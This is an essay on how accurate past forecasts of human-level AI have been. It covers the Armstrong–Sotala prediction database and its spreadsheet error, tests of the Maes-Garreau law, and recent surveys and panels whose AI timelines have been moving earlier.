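Collecting every forecast that can be found, famous or not, can help reduce selection bias. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about artificial intelligence made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for them on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave some indication of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

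Few forecasters had given a simple date, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for something slightly below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

These choices can change a forecast's apparent error by decades. In 1965 I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not "within the twentieth century". Using the end of that period as his forecast gives 2000, while using the midpoint between 1965 and 2000 gives 1982 and makes him look 18 years more optimistic. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers to settle such cases, and he and Sotala published the data so that others could make their own estimates.

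Experts' dates commonly differed by 50 years, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence for an old suspicion that people in the field like to predict machine intelligence about 20 years ahead. A date that close makes a researcher's work seem important, but the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can show it was wrong.

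If people always say 20 years, nearly all of them will be too early. If the event happened in 2025, someone who said it in 1960 would be 45 years too early, someone in 1985 would be 20 years too early, and someone in 2005 would be exactly right. The errors come from repeating the same answer, and the person who was right would look very skilled despite having given that answer too.

But repeating the answer can be reasonable. Suppose the machine depends on one missing discovery, which has a 3.4% chance of being made in any year. It then has an even chance of being made within 20 years. If it hasn't been made after ten years, the yearly chance is unchanged, so the best estimate is still 20 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. A person who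 shared McCarthy's view that the field was waiting for discoveries could honestly have said "about 20 years" in every decade.

Armstrong and Sotala also picked out 15 predictions that had already failed. Their horizons were spread in roughly the same way as those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objected that censoring undermines this comparison. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts machine intelligence in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2005 only three of the nine predictions have failed, and their average horizon is 13 years, compared with 20 for the whole set. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest. If they don't, later forecasters must have given shorter horizons than earlier ones, so the two groups weren't forecasting in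 the same way.

### The spreadsheet error

People most often quoted the conclusion that experts did no better than anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 of the predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts, and that the two groups' horizons were almost identical. If that were right, knowing about artificial intelligence would not help anyone predict when it would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim.

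AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concluded that the finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column that divided people into experts and non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, for example from a model, from a philosophical argument or from "expert authority". The "expert authority" label, which applied to exactly 62 predictions, covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and outsiders who relied on what experts had told them. Sotala agreed that this was probably what had happened, and both men accepted that the finding was an error.

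Because of the mix-up, Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared at least once as an "expert" and at least once as a "non-expert", depending on whether they had given reasons that time. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while several people who worked on AI did not. The overall cluster at 16 to 25 years does not depend on these labels, so correcting them does not change it.

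AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by field, and Armstrong compared how far ahead each group's dates were. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
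| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". People trying to build general intelligence expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Either they knew something the others didn't, or people who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The table cannot separate the two explanations.

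Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting the dates, and the error does not affect it. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task many times and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level machine intelligence does it a few times in a career and usually gets no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady work whose length managers can estimate fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came 14 years later. They wrote that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, though its age hinted that a proof was not imminent.

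### What the cleaned set of forecasts shows

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. Its staff removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts that were not about general intelligence, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. They also added a few forecasts that the original search had missed, which left 65.

Forecasts made before and after 2000 had similar horizons, but the six made before 1980 all had horizons shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each of these forecasts would have had about an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been about (½)⁶, or 1.6%.

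This is the best statistical evidence that the early forecasters were unusually hopeful. The 1.6% figure makes it look stronger than it is, because the calculation treats the six forecasts as independent. If they all reflected one shared opinion, they would count as only one forecast. The field was tiny, and its members influenced each other. In 1961 Minsky wrote that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view of how far machines would go.

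Michie's poll is evidence against a bias towards early dates. AI Impacts compared the poll's 50-year median with the medians of ten surveys made since 2005, and only two of those ten were longer. The likely reason, which Grace gave, is that Michie's respondents made forecasts because he asked for them, rather than volunteering them.

Modern data show the same effect on a smaller scale. AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Where the difference was clear, the survey dates ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later than the statements, and AI Impacts put the typical gap at around a decade. A selection effect of that size would explain part of Simon's or Good's error but far from all of it, since most of their dates were more than 40 years too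 early.

Even the cleaned set covers a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The interviews appeared mostly on a website MIRI had created, and MIRI also paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from other circles, such as mainstream machine learning, would have found a different set of forecasts. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern. That seems right for the 20-year cluster too, since it may only be the answer favoured in a few social circles.

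### Did people expect to be saved just in time?

One popular explanation of early dates is that forecasters are afraid of dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that a great technological rescue will come just before the end of their own lives. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It links forecasts of machine intelligence to forecasts of immortality, because many people who hoped for superhuman machines expected them to cure ageing.

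Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They compared the year the machine was predicted to arrive with the forecaster's expected year of death. In 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, the two were within five years of each other. As a rough comparison, if the gaps were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about nine would fall in that ten-year window by chance, so the excess of three is very weak support for the law.

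The law also implies that older forecasters should give shorter horizons, since they have fewer years left in which the technology could save them. AI Impacts checked this in the cleaned set and found almost no correlation between age and horizon (−0.017), with young and old forecasters giving much the same range of answers.

Both tests used forecasts of machine intelligence. The motive should be stronger among people who predicted longer life, and several of their dates do fall late in the forecaster's own expected lifetime. Comfort's date of 1990 was the year he turned 70, Esfandiary would have turned 70 in 2000, and Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029. However, Comfort and Esfandiary were both around 50 when they gave a date about 20 years ahead, and a man of 50 could expect to live roughly another 25 years. Almost any middle-aged person who gives the usual 20-year answer will therefore name a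 date shortly before they can expect to die. Separating bias from this habit would require forecasts of longer life from many people of different ages.

None of the datasets above includes forecasts about life extension. Wang and Potter searched only for predictions about AI, and the studies below that go beyond AI cover technology in general. The evidence about life extension comes from individual forecasts in journals, popular books and newspaper reports, where selection is probably strongest. Press coverage can also make a forecast seem bolder, as Wilson's did by leaving out Bjorksten's warning that 800 years was a theoretical limit.

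### How other long-range forecasts did

Forecasts covering many technologies can show whether forecasters generally predict early dates. The best-known list from the period is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright later asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to judge each forecast. They rated about 45% as accurate.

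Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible expert could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 would happen, they were very overconfident, but they may have meant only that 90 to 95 had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the harsher reading because they rated a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations at even money "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely. Even at 83% each, they would have expected nearly twice as many to come true as did.

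The list can't show which dates were too late, because something Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 counts as a success even if it arrived in 1975. Some of their errors also went beyond bad timing. The worst-rated forecasts included the use of nuclear explosives in mining, which people largely gave up, and human hibernation for months or years, which is related to the hope behind cryonics. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Engineers in 1967 could already see how to build those, but nobody knew how to put a person safely into hibernation.

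Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had measured the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from any of them. Many forecasts were too vague to score. He mentions RAND's 1964 prediction of general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases, which could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones, and which came true in the second sense. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and usually had little to gain from being right. Researchers seldom compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as assuming that the current trend would continue, so nobody can tell whether a correct forecast took skill.

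Vague wording makes bias especially hard to measure, because a judge who suspects that forecasters were too hopeful can read each prediction strictly and find that it failed. For example, the scoring of the 1973 panel's nine products depended heavily on whether a talking typewriter had to match a human typist.

The software engineer Dan Luu scored futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. To avoid choosing easy targets, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He rated 7% of Kurzweil's predictions as correct, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. He found several others' predictions too vague to score. For contrast, he added some forecasters he remembered as good, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%. Luu admits that choosing these from memory could bias the comparison.

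Judges disagree widely about Kurzweil's record. He claims that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu checked a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited in support of that figure, and got 7%. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess predictions from one of Kurzweil's books and judged the results surprisingly good, though well short of his own assessment. The lists were different, but differences this large in the results show how much depends on what a judge accepts as close enough.

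Luu's explanation of the errors is more useful than his percentages. He thinks the poor forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and rarely studied their own mistakes. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year" of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a full year every year, which is the rate escape velocity needs. Luu puts the actual gain at 0.2 years per year in the US and 0.3 worldwide, where much of it came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil's starting figure was therefore more than twice the US rate.

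By 2016 Kurzweil's date had moved from 2011 to 2029, where he has kept it. Such revisions allow a test of bias before the event happens. In the example of the missing discovery, each year without success makes the expected date one year later. A forecaster whose date moves later faster than that has concluded that the problem is harder than it had seemed, and so that the old date was too early. Kurzweil's date moved 18 years in 15. Good's central date moved about 15 years in 11, and Moravec's dates for machines that think like people moved by decades between 1978 and 1988. These three men kept publishing, so they may not be typical, but all of them revised their dates in the direction that optimism bias would produce.

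### Which way the errors run now

Recent forecasters of AI have instead been moving their dates earlier. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. A similar survey about 14 months earlier had given 2060. By the standard that counts against Kurzweil and Good, the 2022 respondents' date was too late, because the 2023 respondents brought it forward by 13 years after an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

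The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their dates for artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost.

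In the table, the horizon is the median date minus the year of the survey.

| Survey | Event | Median date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Adult human level | 2022 | 50 years |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 | 93 years |
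| Expert panel, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 years |

Researchers in 2023 therefore expected to wait about half as long as Michie's respondents did, and for a much more demanding event, since a machine at "adult human level" might still be clumsier or more expensive than a person at many jobs. The panel was a little more cautious than its 2050 date suggests, because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen this century. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date of even odds to roughly 2057.

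None of these dates is precise. Once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet in 2023 the question about tasks and the question about occupations produced dates almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also found that people who named a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave chances for fixed years implied 34 years. Michie offered his respondents fixed periods, so his median may be longer than it would have been if he had asked them to name a year.

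No one can score these forecasts yet, but the dates for forecasts of smaller steps have passed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people forecasting questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

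AI advanced faster than both groups expected. On three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the results that occurred a 21% to 44% chance, and the superforecasters only 7% to 20%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

On climate technology, the experts made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The organisers had asked everyone the same questions and scored all the answers that were due, so they did not select forecasts for boldness or fame. If people had a general tendency to expect technology too soon, it should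 have appeared in both subjects.

Progress in mathematics has been an even larger surprise. In 2025 the median member of the expert panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions that OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

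Other forecasters gave dates that were no earlier. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, was that someone would solve the next Millennium problem in September 2031 (isinlor, 2020). Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

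Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a stricter condition, which requires an AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not settle the question because Levent Alpöge guided the work. The prize money is also undecided. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Clay Institute's president as saying that its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

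Censoring can also make forecasts look too late. A judge in 2001 saw only the dates that had expired, which were bound to be too early, but a judge in 2026 who looks only at what AI has already achieved will find mostly dates that were too late, because the achievements that are taking longer than expected have not happened yet. This objection applies to the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, but not to the three tests of language models, because the forecasters predicted scores for fixed dates and the organisers would have counted a disappointing score too.

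Another forecast with a fixed date supports the same conclusion. In April and May 2026, the expert panel predicted the length of software task that an AI would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a skilled person would need, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, more than double the best result when the survey opened, which was 1.5 hours.

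Better-than-expected scores on particular tests do not prove that 2047 or 2050 is too late a date for the full range of abilities, because the last few may take much longer than the first. The researchers' definition for 2047 includes every physical task, and household robots are still unreliable. The leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel rejected those dates. The experts' forecasts are about 20 years later than the company leaders'.
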